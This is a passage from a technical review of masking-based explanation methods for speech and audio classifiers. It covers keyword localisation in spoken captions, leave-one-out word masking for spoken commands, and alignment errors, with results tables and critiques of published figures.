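The linear model is also optional. Bolaños and colleagues divided recordings into 100 ms segments, masked random chunks and fitted either a linear model or a random forest. A random forest combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between segments. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses the same segment length and treats the random forest's importance values as a curve over time. The usual importance values of a random forest are never negative, so they don't show whether a segment raised or lowered the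 score.

### Masking only nearby segments

If only nearby sound affects an output, most of LIME's random copies are wasted. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) tested this idea on a phoneme recogniser. The test used one sentence that all 630 speakers had read in TIMIT, a collection of read English in which linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme by hand.

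The recogniser returns a sequence of phonemes rather than a detection score, so Wu and colleagues turned each phoneme into a yes-or-no question. After masking, they lined up the new output with the original one and recorded a 1 if the phoneme was still in its place and a 0 if not. They then compared three ways of making the copies:

- Ordinary LIME silences random segments anywhere in the recording, using the linguists' segments.
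- LIME-WS moves a window along the recording one segment at a time. It silences a fixed number of random segments inside the window and leaves the rest of the recording alone.
- LIME-TS also uses a moving window, but divides the recording into equal slices of 70 ms, close to the 78 ms average of the linguists' segments. It therefore works on recordings that nobody has segmented by hand.

Each method ranked the segments by their weight for a given phoneme. Wu and colleagues counted how often the phoneme's true segment ranked first, in the top three, or in the top five. The last column gives the top-three result for a random ranking.

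| Method | First | Top three | Top five | Top three by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME-WS | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| LIME-TS | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The improvement from LIME to LIME-WS is good evidence for masking locally, since both methods use the same segments. The improvement from LIME-WS to LIME-TS is harder to interpret. Nearly 40% of the true segments overlap more than one 70 ms slice, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if any overlapping slice ranked high enough, which they acknowledge makes it easier for LIME-TS to succeed. Chance explains little of the improvement, as the random results are only slightly better for LIME-TS. But if LIME-WS often chooses the segment next to the true one, the looser rule could turn many of these near misses into successes. A fairer comparison would require the chosen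 slice to cover most of the true segment.

Local masking suits phonemes because a recogniser's output for a phoneme depends mainly on the sound around it. A keyword score is for the whole recording, and the evidence for it could be anywhere in that recording. A moving window would still cover every part, but it would never silence two words a second apart at the same time, so the method couldn't show that either word can substitute for the other.

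### Searching coarsely first

Another way to save runs is to search with wide windows first, then use narrower ones only where the scores are high. Vu and colleagues did this to find the cloned words in their recordings. They scored 500 ms windows every 250 ms, marked those above a threshold and merged nearby marked windows. They then extended each region by 300 ms on both sides and searched it with 150 ms windows every 50 ms.

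A ten-second recording takes 39 runs for the first pass and about 20 for each region, for a reported total of fewer than 100. Using the narrow windows throughout would take 198. A keyword search that refined only the best region would need about 59 runs, or 70% fewer. However, the second pass can't find a word that the first pass missed. The first pass could miss a word if the neighbouring words in a wide window lower the score, so it may be worth refining the best two or three regions.

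Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted a more elaborate version from image classification. Their "Causal" method divides the audio into blocks, ranks them, splits them into smaller blocks and repeats. It ranks each block by its responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other blocks that must also be silent before silencing this one changes the output. Responsibility is 1 if silencing the block alone changes the output, and 1/2 if one other block must also be silent.

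The method turns the ranking into an explanation by adding the highest-ranked frames one by one to a silent recording until the recogniser's output is acceptable. In tests on 100 recordings, the result depended heavily on what counted as acceptable. When the transcript had to match the original exactly, the explanations contained 92% of the frames on average, which hardly narrows down the location. A single keyword should need far less audio than a full transcript, but any search that stops at a threshold will still return a longer stretch if the threshold is strict.

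### Learning the mask

A trained mask network like that of Paissan and colleagues can replace the search. Explaining a recording then takes one run of the classifier and one of the mask network, rather than hundreds of masked runs. This reduces total computation only when there are many recordings to explain, because a mask network must first be trained for each classifier. The mask network also requires the classifier's internal vectors as input.

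Their masks select combinations of time and frequency in environmental sounds, so to find a spoken word, the mask would have to be converted into a position in time. In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce the explanation directly as a waveform. In their user study, this improved the sound quality without making the explanations less faithful to the classifier.

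Speech has had less attention. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) tested learned masks on a set of recordings that included spoken digits. The masks were compact, but on real data they didn't consistently do better than existing methods.

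## How accurately masking locates keywords

Olaleye and colleagues measured how often masking points to the right word, and compared it with three methods that read a location from inside the network. Masked-in found the word in 57.3% of cases. When they trained the same network on better labels, the figure rose to 87.5%. That 30-point gain is much larger than masking's 11-point lead over attention, the next best method.

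### The recordings and the labels

The recordings come from the Flickr8k Audio Caption Corpus, which is based on about 8,000 photographs with five written captions each. Speakers hired online read the captions aloud in English, producing 40,000 recordings of about three seconds each. Olaleye and colleagues used 30,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. The test photographs don't appear in the training data, but every test speaker does, according to figures in Olaleye's thesis, so the scores might be lower for a new voice.

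The speech network normally learns from the output of an image tagger, a classifier that estimates which of the 67 keywords suit each photograph. These estimates are poor labels for speech, partly because speakers sometimes mention things that the photograph doesn't show. For example, the camera isn't visible in a photograph captioned "a girl is posing in front of the camera".

To find out how much these errors matter, Olaleye and colleagues also trained each network on bag-of-words labels from the transcripts. Each label is 1 if the keyword occurs in the caption and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of word order, timing or number of occurrences. This version imitates a perfect tagger, although no real tagger could infer everything a speaker chooses to say. Neither version learns from word times, so any ability to locate a word is a by-product of learning to detect it.

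### The methods that masking competed with

For attention pooling, the network compares a vector for the keyword with the encoder's vector at each time step, then applies a softmax to get weights that add up to 1. The time step with the largest weight is the predicted location, so locating the keyword takes only one run of the network.

Score aggregation requires a network that computes a separate score h_t for the keyword at every time step t. To get one score for the recording, the network combines the T values with this formula:

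(1/r) · log( (1/T) · Σ exp(r · h_t) )

The pooled score is close to the average of the individual scores when r is near 0, and close to their maximum when r is very large. A value in between lets several high-scoring time steps contribute. The predicted location is the time step with the highest h_t. The method works only if no further layers follow the pooling step, because those layers would mix the scores together.

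Grad-CAM is a gradient method from image recognition. Each filter in the encoder's last layer gives one value per time step. Grad-CAM computes how fast the detection score would rise if a filter's value rose, and averages this rate over the recording to get the filter's importance. At each time step, it then multiplies every filter's value by that filter's importance, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It places the keyword at the time step with the highest total.

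Olaleye and colleagues built four networks because some methods need a particular design. CNN-Attend combines the six-layer encoder with attention pooling. CNN-Pool-Attend also uses attention pooling, but its encoder has three layers, with max pooling after the first two. CNN-Pool uses the same three-layer encoder and takes the maximum over the whole recording. PSC, named after its original designers' initials, uses the six-layer encoder and score aggregation.

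### Three tests

All three tests count a location as correct if it falls inside the aligned keyword. They differ in how the recordings reach the localisation step.

In the first test, the keyword is known to be present, and the method only has to locate it. The result is the percentage of occurrences the method locates correctly.

In the second test, the method proposes a location only if the detector's score for the whole recording is above 0.5. Otherwise, the detector has missed the word. The result is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the fraction of proposed locations that are right) and R is recall (the fraction of words the system finds).

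In the third test, the detector ranks all recordings by their score for a keyword. The result is the percentage of the top ten that both contain the keyword and have it located correctly, averaged over keywords. This resembles what a linguist would see after typing a word into a search tool.

Olaleye illustrates the first two tests with the keyword "man" and four recordings, which amount to the following cases.

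| Recording | Contains "man" | Score above 0.5 | Location falls inside "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Not applicable |

When the keyword is known to be present, the method locates it correctly two out of three times. When the system must first detect the keyword, only one of its three detections has the correct location, so precision is 1/3. Olaleye gives recall as 1/2, which means that recording 2 counts as a miss but recording 3 lowers only precision. The F1 score is then 0.40. Under the usual definition, recall would be 1/3, since the system found one of three occurrences.

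The published precision and recall figures for the photograph-trained networks fit this lenient rule to within about 0.1 percentage points. The usual definition would lower attention's F1 score by about one point, which hardly affects the comparison between methods but matters for the strange masked-out result below.

### Masked-in against attention

The first table gives the results for networks trained on the image tagger's labels. All figures are percentages.

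| Network | Method | Keyword known to be present | Detection first (F1) | Ranking first (top ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Attend | Masked-in | 57.3 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| CNN-Attend | Attention | 46.0 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| CNN-Attend | Masked-out | 25.1 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| CNN-Pool-Attend | Masked-in | 41.6 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| CNN-Pool-Attend | Attention | 16.5 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| CNN-Pool-Attend | Masked-out | 22.3 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
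| PSC | Score aggregation | 13.7 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| CNN-Pool | Grad-CAM | 12.7 | 8.1 | 4.2 |

The second table gives the results for the same networks trained on bag-of-words labels.

| Network | Method | Keyword known to be present | Detection first (F1) | Ranking first (top ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Attend | Masked-in | 87.5 | 79.8 | 86.6 |
| CNN-Attend | Attention | 73.7 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| CNN-Attend | Masked-out | 28.2 | 57.8 | 7.9 |
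| CNN-Pool-Attend | Masked-in | 57.3 | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| CNN-Pool-Attend | Attention | 33.6 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| CNN-Pool-Attend | Masked-out | 28.7 | 48.1 | 11.9 |
| PSC | Score aggregation | 61.5 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| CNN-Pool | Grad-CAM | 13.3 | 17.4 | 15.2 |

With the tagger's labels, masked-in beats attention by 11 points when the keyword is known to be present, the two are level after detection, and attention leads by 10 points after ranking. All three tests use the same CNN-Attend detector, so their results must differ because of which recordings each test includes.

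Judging from the published figures, masked-in does better than attention mainly on recordings that a real search would have thrown out because the detector missed the keyword. CNN-Attend detects only 28.2% of the keyword occurrences in the test set. Among those, attention puts 74% of its locations inside the word and masked-in puts 73%. To reach 57.3% overall, masked-in must therefore locate about 51% of the occurrences that the detector missed, compared with about 35% for attention. Masked-in would help someone who already knows from another source that the word is there, such as a linguist with a rough list of the words in each recording.

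Masked-in does worse than attention at the top of the ranking, locating the keyword in only 50% of the top-ten recordings that contain it, compared with 73% for attention. This is probably because captions with several related words get the highest scores, and a related word can score very well when masking removes everything else. Training on the tagger's labels encourages this, which is why masked-in sometimes picks "surfer" for "ocean". Results with bag-of-words labels support this explanation, since masked-in then locates the keyword in about 90% of the top-ten recordings that contain it, compared with 83% for attention.

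Olaleye and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between training runs. In a later study, the same researchers trained a similar English attention network three times, and its accuracy with the keyword known to be present averaged 44.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If masking scores vary by a similar amount, retraining alone is unlikely to explain the gaps of 10 and 11 points, but it could explain the 0.3-point difference after detection.

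### Grad-CAM and score aggregation

Grad-CAM finds only 12.7% of the words. Better labels raise CNN-Pool's detection F1 from 31.2% to 81.2%, but raise Grad-CAM's accuracy by just 0.6 points. The problem must therefore be Grad-CAM itself or its match with this network. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM suits classifiers that choose one class, where raising one class's probability lowers the others. A keyword detector can give several words high scores at once, so the gradients for one keyword may also reflect the evidence for others.

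The comparison with masking isn't quite fair to Grad-CAM, which was applied to a different network, CNN-Pool, whose encoder also gave worse locations with attention and masked-in. The closest match is masked-in on CNN-Pool-Attend, which has the same encoder and reaches 41.6%. Masking still leads by 29 points in that comparison, down from 45 points when the best results are compared.

Score aggregation depends much more on the labels, and rises from 13.7% to 61.5%. It was designed for bag-of-words labels and works reasonably well with them, but masked-in on CNN-Attend beats it by at least 11 points in all three tests with those labels.

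### Why silencing the word works so badly

Masked-out finds the word in 25.1% of cases, less than half the rate for masked-in on the same network. Olaleye and colleagues don't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the rest of the caption still supports the keyword, but this doesn't seem to be the main one. If "surfer" and "wave" keep the score for "ocean" high, silencing "ocean" may lower the score less than silencing something else. With bag-of-words labels, the network should rely more on the word itself, and masked-in's improvement suggests that it does. If related words were the main problem, masked-out should also improve greatly, but it rises by only 3 points, to 28.2%, while masked-in rises by 30.

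Another explanation, inferred from how the search works, is that a masked-out window may need to remove only part of the word to lower the score, so many different masked-out windows can do nearly equally well. A masked-in window, by contrast, must contain enough of the word for the network to detect it.

If a word lasts 240 ms, the window lasts 600 ms, and silencing half of the word is enough to suppress the detection, the middle of the window can be up to 300 ms from the middle of the word. The word itself extends only 120 ms either way, so if all these windows score about the same, the middle of the chosen window falls inside the word 40% of the time. For a masked-in window that must contain the whole word, the figure is 67%. The calculated gap is in the same direction as the measured gap, but smaller.

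Neither explanation fully accounts for the ranking test. With bag-of-words labels, 95.7% of the top-ten recordings contain the keyword, but masked-out locates it in only 7.9% of the top ten, roughly the rate expected from picking a random moment in a three-second caption. Saturation may be the cause, since these recordings have the highest scores. If the score stays extremely close to 1 wherever the silence falls, rounding can make the scores for different windows identical, leaving the search no basis for choosing one. Logging the raw number z for every window would have tested this.

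### A masked-out result that doesn't add up

With bag-of-words labels, masked-out locates 28.2% of the words when they are known to be present, but its F1 score is 57.8% when the detector must first detect them. The higher second score is surprising because detection errors make that test harder.

F1 and accuracy are different measures, and F1 can be the higher of the two, especially under the lenient recall rule. We can check whether that is enough. For every 100 occurrences of a keyword, CNN-Attend with bag-of-words labels detects 79.6, misses 20.4 and raises about 9 false alarms. Suppose that masked-out locates 28.2 of the 100, and that all of these are among the 79.6. The other 51.4 detections have the wrong location, which makes about 60.6 false positives in total. The F1 score is twice the number of correct locations divided by that same number plus the false positives and the misses:

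56.4 / (56.4 + 60.6 + 20.4) = 0.41

So with 28.2% accuracy, the F1 score can be at most 41%. An F1 of 57.8% would require masked-out to locate about 44 of the 100 occurrences. CNN-Pool-Attend has the same problem, since its reported F1 of 48.1% exceeds its maximum of about 40%. All the other pairs of results in the two tables pass this check.

Olaleye repeats both masked-out figures without comment. Most likely, either the two tests used different settings or scoring rules for masked-out, or one of them contains a mistake. The 28.2% seems more trustworthy because masked-out also did very badly in the ranking test. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 57.8% shouldn't count as evidence that masked-out works well after detection.

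### What held the scores back

Most of the errors in the second and third tests happen before masking begins. If CNN-Attend with the tagger's labels located every detected word perfectly, its F1 score would still be 32.7%. Errors in location lower the score by another 7 or 8 points. In the ranking test, only 43.7% of the top-ten recordings contain the keyword. Olaleye and colleagues suggest using one model to detect keywords and another to locate them.

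Localisation also depends on the encoder. Max pooling keeps the largest of every three neighbouring values, which discards some timing information. With the tagger's labels and the keyword known to be present, attention's score falls from 46.0% on CNN-Attend to 16.5% on CNN-Pool-Attend, and masked-in's falls from 57.3% to 41.6%. Olaleye and colleagues explain that pooling makes it harder to trace an output back to the filter behind it. That explanation fits attention, which reads the encoder's time steps, but masking doesn't trace anything back through the network. The two encoders also differ in depth and number of filters, and CNN-Pool-Attend is a worse detector overall, with an F1 of 27.5%, so the comparison can't show how much of masked-in's drop is due to max pooling.

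Accuracy also varies between keywords, with F1 for masked-in after detection ranging from 1.4% for "dogs" to 65.7% for "beach". These figures cover only 45 of the 67 keywords, because the detector didn't score the other 22 above 0.5 on any test recording. "Dogs" occurs about twice as often as "beach" in the training counts that Olaleye lists, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain its low F1.

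The image tagger explains part of the variation. Words that it recognises well in photographs, such as "beach", "snow" and "soccer", tend to be easy to locate in speech. Words such as "camera", "air" and "wearing" are hard for both systems. "Dogs", "car" and "football" are exceptions, as the tagger does well on them and the speech network doesn't. Olaleye and colleagues attribute this to words that often appear alongside them, such as "three" before "dogs". Such words can't fully explain the result for "football", because masked-in pointed to "football" itself in 15 of the 20 recordings with the highest detection scores for that keyword.

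### What researchers did next

These results date from 2022. Kamper, a co-author of that study, has since worked on at least five other studies of the same problem, none of which uses masking. The earlier of these use attention, which Kamper and Olaleye had introduced for this task before they tried masking. In *Attention-Based Keyword Localisation in Speech using Visual Grounding* (2021), attention beat score aggregation by about 17 points of F1. One reason to prefer attention, according to Olaleye's thesis, is that masking needs more computation.

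In *YFACC*, Olaleye, Oneață and Kamper (2022) moved from English to Yorùbá, which has more than 44 million native speakers but few speech collections. They recorded one speaker reading 6,000 translated captions, and a native speaker marked the keyword times by hand in the 500 test recordings. The user types an English keyword, and the network searches for the matching Yorùbá word. Attention located 23.1% of the words known to be present, compared with 5.3% for random guessing. When the network first had to detect whether the keyword was present, precision was 16.0%. Starting from a network already trained on English captions raised the share of words located to 35.0% and precision to 22.8%.

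In *Towards visually prompted keyword localisation for zero-resource spoken languages*, Nortje and Kamper (2022) replaced the written keyword with a picture. Their network compares every part of the picture with every moment of the recording and takes the moment with the highest attention weight as the keyword's location. On 34 English keywords, it reached an F1 score of 48.7%, against 32.2% for an earlier network that takes written keywords. But Nortje and Kamper had used transcripts to choose training examples that shared a keyword. When a real image tagger chose the examples instead, F1 fell to 24.2%.

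In *Improved Visually Prompted Keyword Localisation in Real Low-Resource Settings*, Nortje, Oneață and Kamper (2024) partly replaced the transcripts by collecting a few isolated recordings of each keyword and searching the training captions for similar sounds. F1 reached 39.1% in English, against 50.1% with perfect examples, but only 4.4% in Yorùbá, against 44.1%. The search was right 70% of the time in English but only 37% in Yorùbá. As in the 2022 masking study, the quality of the training labels made a large difference.

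The two most recent studies do not use a detector. In *Connecting Speech to Words through Images*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) find a word by looking for sounds that recur across recordings. To locate "snow", they use image-captioning programs to select photographs that show snow. They then compare each moment in the spoken caption of one such photograph with the spoken captions of the others. A stretch of sound with close matches in many of them is probably "snow".

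A stricter test required the method to return a stretch of audio rather than a point. The overlap between that stretch and the true word had to be at least half of the total time the two covered. Of the top ten results for each keyword, 67.1% passed with the new method and 44.4% with an updated attention network. The new method's advantage seems to come from finding the right recordings, because among the top-ten recordings that contained the keyword, attention passed in 83% and the new method in 80%. However, attention had fewer such recordings, and they may have been easier.

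Pirlogeanu and colleagues didn't include masking in this comparison. Masked-in would be easy to test because it already returns a window with a start and an end, but its windows tend to be wide, which would lower its score. A 240 ms word fills only 40% of a 600 ms window, which isn't enough overlap to pass.

A follow-up, *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026), applied the approach to Hindi speech with English keywords. It also subtracted matches with recordings whose photographs don't show the keyword, so that common words and words that often occur with the keyword score lower. This raised the share of correct results in the top ten from 23.6% to 49.9%, compared with 10.4% for the attention network. Selecting the recordings with transcripts instead of photographs gave 89.8%.

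These methods are now a better starting point than the 2022 detector for a linguist searching a collection. They can't replace masking for an engineer who wants to know why a particular detector gave a high score, because they locate words by comparing recordings, without running the detector.

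## Masking one transcribed word at a time

An engineer explaining a single decision usually knows what the speaker said or can get a transcript from a speech recogniser. The transcript already divides the recording into words, so the engineer doesn't need to try hundreds of windows. Pastor and colleagues silence each word in turn and report one number per word.

### The procedure

The method has four steps:

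1. Transcribe the recording with WhisperX, or use an existing transcript.
2. Align the transcript with the audio to get a start and an end time for each word.
3. Set every sample of one word to zero and run the classifier on the altered recording.
4. Subtract the new probability of the class from the original probability, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next word.

Each word's score is the amount by which masking that word lowers the probability of the class the model predicted for the original recording. This is a leave-one-out method, so a five-word command takes six runs of the model, one on the original recording and one for each masked word.

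Pastor and colleagues zero the word instead of cutting it out, to keep the recording the same length. Cutting would also join the neighbouring words, so removing "bedroom" from "turn up the bedroom heat" would leave "turn up the heat", a natural command with a different correct answer. Zeroing leaves a gap that the model can detect, which causes other problems.

Pastor and colleagues also tested LIME, with 1,000 randomly masked copies of each recording. This is wasteful for short commands. A five-word command has only 32 combinations of silent and audible words, so most of the 1,000 copies are duplicates. Running each combination once would take less computation and remove the randomness.

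The method is part of the Python library ferret, whose *Speech XAI* documentation shows that a user needs only a model, an audio file and a few lines of code to apply it.

### "Turn up the bedroom heat"

This command comes from Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of spoken commands to home assistants. The model is wav2vec 2.0, a general speech network that other researchers had adapted to these commands. It got the action, the object and the location right, and silencing each word lowered their probabilities by these amounts:

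| Silenced word | Fall for "increase" (action) | Fall for "heat" (object) | Fall for "bedroom" (location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn" | 0.250 | 0 | 0.002 |
| "up" | 0.545 | 0 | 0.006 |
| "the" | 0.260 | 0 | 0.087 |
| "bedroom" | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| "heat" | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |

The word we'd expect has the highest score in each column. Oddly, "the" scores 0.260 for "increase", slightly more than "turn" does.

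One possible reason is that the model learned whole phrases. Fluent Speech Commands contains only 248 different sentences, according to *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, Gatto's 2024–2025 master's thesis, which extends this method. In a set this small, "up the" could be a good sign of "increase" even though "the" has nothing to do with increasing anything.

The mask on "the" may also have silenced the end of "up", the most important word in the sentence. The two words run together in speech, so the aligner may have started "the" too early. This is less likely because aligners like WhisperX more often mark words as too short, but this recording could be an exception.

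Alternatively, the gap itself may have disturbed the model, whatever sound it replaced. Silencing "heat" lowers "increase" by only 0.021, so not every gap has this effect, though a gap in the middle of a phrase could have a larger effect than one at the end. A few more runs would help separate these explanations. For example, if the score for "the" disappears when the mask starts 50 ms later, the mask was probably damaging "up".

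The score of 0.260 for "the" means that the probability of "increase" fell by 26 percentage points when "the" was silent and everything else was audible, not that "the" accounts for 26% of the decision. The scores in a column don't have to add up to 1. They total 1.215 for the action, 0.564 for the object and 1.415 for the location. Because the effects of words can overlap, silencing "bedroom" removes almost all of the probability for the location, and silencing "heat" alone still removes 0.323.

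Because the units are words, researchers can average scores from different recordings. Pastor and colleagues did this across the 3,793 test recordings to see which words supported each action. "Pause" supported "deactivate", as it should, but it also supported "decrease". An engineer could use these averages to find commands that the model is likely to confuse.

### Testing the scores on three collections

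To check the scores, Pastor and colleagues adapted two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An explanation here is a ranking of words, so each measure is an average over several cut-offs.

Suppose a model gives a command a probability of 0.95, and silencing the top one, two and three words lowers it to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. The drops are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and comprehensiveness is their mean, 0.70. If keeping only the top one, two and three words gives 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95, the drops from 0.95 are 0.40, 0.10 and 0, and sufficiency is their mean, about 0.17. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

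Besides Fluent Speech Commands, the tests used 1,441 Italian commands from ITALIC, with 60 possible intents, and 942 recordings from IEMOCAP, in which actors perform scenes with different emotions. The baseline gave each word a random score between −1 and 1.

| Measure | Method | Action | Object | Location | ITALIC intent | IEMOCAP emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Leave-one-out | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.467 | 0.693 | 0.507 |
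| Comprehensiveness | LIME | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.481 | 0.723 | 0.484 |
| Comprehensiveness | Random | 0.299 | 0.251 | 0.192 | 0.325 | 0.274 |
| Sufficiency | Leave-one-out | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.310 |
| Sufficiency | LIME | 0.165 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.264 |
| Sufficiency | Random | 0.483 | 0.447 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.454 |

Both methods beat random scores in every case. LIME beats leave-one-out in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.05. Leave-one-out therefore gives most of the benefit with a small fraction of the computation.

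The comprehensiveness results are weaker evidence than they look. Leave-one-out ranks words by how far the probability falls when each is silenced, and comprehensiveness starts by silencing the top word and measuring the same fall, so no other ranking can do better at that step. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the methods and the measures are closely connected. Sufficiency is a fairer test of leave-one-out because it runs the model on only a few isolated words, which leave-one-out never does. On the action slot, leave-one-out's ranking reduces the shortfall from 0.483 to 0.161, so the words it ranks highest provide most of what the model needs.

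Both measures have a softer form for text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes it as zeroing random parts of each word's vector, with the number of parts depending on the word's importance, so that the altered input stays closer to what the model saw in training. Pastor and colleagues used only the ordinary form.

The results are least convincing for emotion, where keeping the top words still leaves an average shortfall of 0.264 or more. A speaker's emotion often lies in the tone of voice, which runs through the whole sentence. In one IEMOCAP recording, an actor says "It's really romantic" while laughing, and the model correctly predicts "happy" with a probability of 0.95. "Really" has the highest LIME score of any word, at 0.24. But when Pastor and colleagues lowered the recording's pitch by half a semitone, the probability of "happy" dropped to 0.329. Masking words can't reveal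 this kind of evidence, so they also measured the effects of changing pitch and speed and of adding noise and echo.

### What people thought of the explanations

Pastor and colleagues also asked 35 people from nearby university courses and research laboratories to judge the LIME explanations. Most had at least moderate experience with machine learning but no experience with explainable AI. All 35 preferred the real explanations to random ones. They then rated ten explanations from each collection of commands on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.13 for Fluent Speech Commands and 3.37 for ITALIC.

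These ratings measure plausibility, because the instructions asked participants whether the scores matched their expectations and whether a person would give the same explanation. Someone who expects "up" to explain "increase" will approve of a high score for "up" whether or not the model used that word, and will see a high score for "the" as a mistake even if the model relied on it. The study therefore shows that people find the explanations reasonable, but it can't show that the explanations are correct.

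### Errors in the transcript and the word times

Aligning the masks with transcribed words gives units that people understand and removes the need to choose a window width. It also seems to make the scores more repeatable. Shen and colleagues found acceptable agreement between separately trained models only when they masked whole words in a task that depends on words. But every error in the transcript or the word timings carries over into the attribution.

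Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Pastor and colleagues measured WhisperX's word error rate at 1.72% on Fluent Speech Commands, 7.49% on ITALIC and 15.77% on IEMOCAP. The IEMOCAP rate is about one error for every six words spoken.

Some of these errors do little harm. If the recogniser writes "beat" for "heat", the mask may still cover the right sound, leaving only the label wrong. A missing word is worse, because the method never masks that word separately. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of decoding language from brain activity, gives an example of an automatic transcript that dropped "didn't" from "the short-eared people didn't really know the secrets". If a model's answer depended on "didn't", a word-by-word explanation based on that transcript would have no entry for it.

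Word times can be wrong even when the transcription is correct. In *FA-Bench* (2026), Chu, Dong and colleagues found that Whisper places words about 150 ms too early and that several commercial services place them more than 50 ms too late. A mask that starts and ends 150 ms early covers only the first 90 ms of a 240 ms word, plus the 150 ms before it, and would miss a 100 ms "the" completely. WhisperX uses a separate alignment model instead of Whisper's own times, so it is worth checking which times the software returns. According to *FuseAlign*, most tests of aligners use short, clean recordings with perfect transcripts, so they understate the errors in practice.

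Most aligners also have no category for the laughter, breaths and fillers such as "um" that occur in spontaneous speech. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) points out that aligners easily assign these sounds to neighbouring words or silences. In the "romantic" recording, a mask meant for one word could therefore have removed some of the laughter too, and the laughter's effect on the model's decision would be attributed to the word.

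Even a perfectly placed word boundary cuts through connected sound, because speakers begin to shape one sound while still producing the last. The end of a vowel therefore often reveals the consonant that follows. Such transitions can affect a model's output. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) cites a study of speech disorders in which transitions between consonants and vowels helped to reverse a classifier's decisions. When a mask stops exactly at the boundary, some evidence of the masked word remains in the neighbouring words. A wider mask removes that evidence but also damages those words, so it makes sense to try both and check whether the ranking changes.

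Pastor and colleagues never mask the pauses between words. They assume that pauses don't affect the classification because pauses carry no meaning, but they didn't test this. Shen and colleagues also discarded everything outside the words. By contrast, *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), which explains a detector of fake speech with Grad-CAM instead of masking, scores non-speech segments too. Scoring them is safer when nobody knows what the model relies on, because a method that leaves out pauses can't show that they matter.

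### Going down to phonemes

Gatto applied leave-one-out to the phonemes of "Turn up the bedroom heat" and then to pairs of neighbouring phonemes within each word. The table compares some of the results with the scores for whole words.

| Part removed | Increase | Heat | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up", as a word | 0.545 | 0 | 0.006 |
| "up", as a pair of phonemes | 0.271 | 0 | 0.024 |
| "the", as a word | 0.260 | 0 | 0.087 |
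| "the", as a pair of phonemes | 0.001 | 0 | 0.626 |
| Vowel of "the" | 0.001 | 0 | 0.738 |
| First vowel of "bedroom" | 0 | 0 | 0.968 |
| "heat", as a word | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |
| First two phonemes of "heat" | 0.011 | 0.666 | 0.139 |
| Vowel of "heat" | 0.116 | 0 | 0.027 |

Masking individual phonemes can show which part of a word matters. Almost the whole effect of "bedroom" on the location comes from its first vowel. But masking one phoneme at a time can also miss evidence. Removing any single phoneme of "heat" has no effect on the object, while removing the first two together lowers the object's probability by 0.666.

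The two results for "the" are more troubling because the word consists of exactly two phonemes, so removing both should have the same effect as removing the word. But when the phonemes are removed instead of the word, the score for "increase" falls from 0.260 to 0.001, and the score for "bedroom" rises from 0.087 to 0.626. The scores for "up" differ by a factor of two. One likely cause is that Gatto took the phoneme times from a different aligner. Another is that Gatto's program can either silence a sound or cut it out, and it cuts by default, so the phoneme results may come from cutting instead of zeroing. In either case, the puzzling 0.260 for "increase" depends on details of the method and shouldn't be treated as a firm fact about the model.

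Gatto suggests that the vowel of "the" may matter for "bedroom" because the aligner included part of the following "b" in it. But removing the "b" lowers the probability by only 0.022, so the alignment error would have to extend into the vowel of "bedroom" to explain a score of 0.738. Gatto also listened to the altered recordings and judged that the vowel of "the" was in the right place, so the cause remains unknown.

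Alignment was worse in other languages. For an Italian question about the weather, the phoneme times did not cover the end of the recording, and every score was close to zero. In the French sentence "J'aime les chansons de Jacques Brel", the "J'" scored highly, but Gatto could hear that cutting it also removed part of "aime" ("like"), the word that a person would expect to matter.

Hand-marked phonemes avoid these alignment errors, but the explanations can still be less accurate for some speakers than for others. In the phoneme tests by Wu and colleagues, the moving-window version of LIME with hand-marked segments ranked the right segment first for 50% of phonemes from male speakers and 43% from female speakers. They attribute the gap to the recogniser's training data, which was 70% male.

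### Silencing consonants and numbers in speech recognisers

Two studies from 2026 use aligned masking to study speech recognisers, which return words instead of a class probability. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking*, wanted to know which consonants matter most for understanding a word, so that speech therapists could work on those first. They cut single words out of recordings in English, Spanish, German and Czech, and kept only those that a recogniser transcribed correctly. They then silenced one consonant at a time and counted how often the recogniser got the word wrong. To account for transitions between sounds, they extended each mask by 25% of the length of the phoneme on either side, without going beyond the word.

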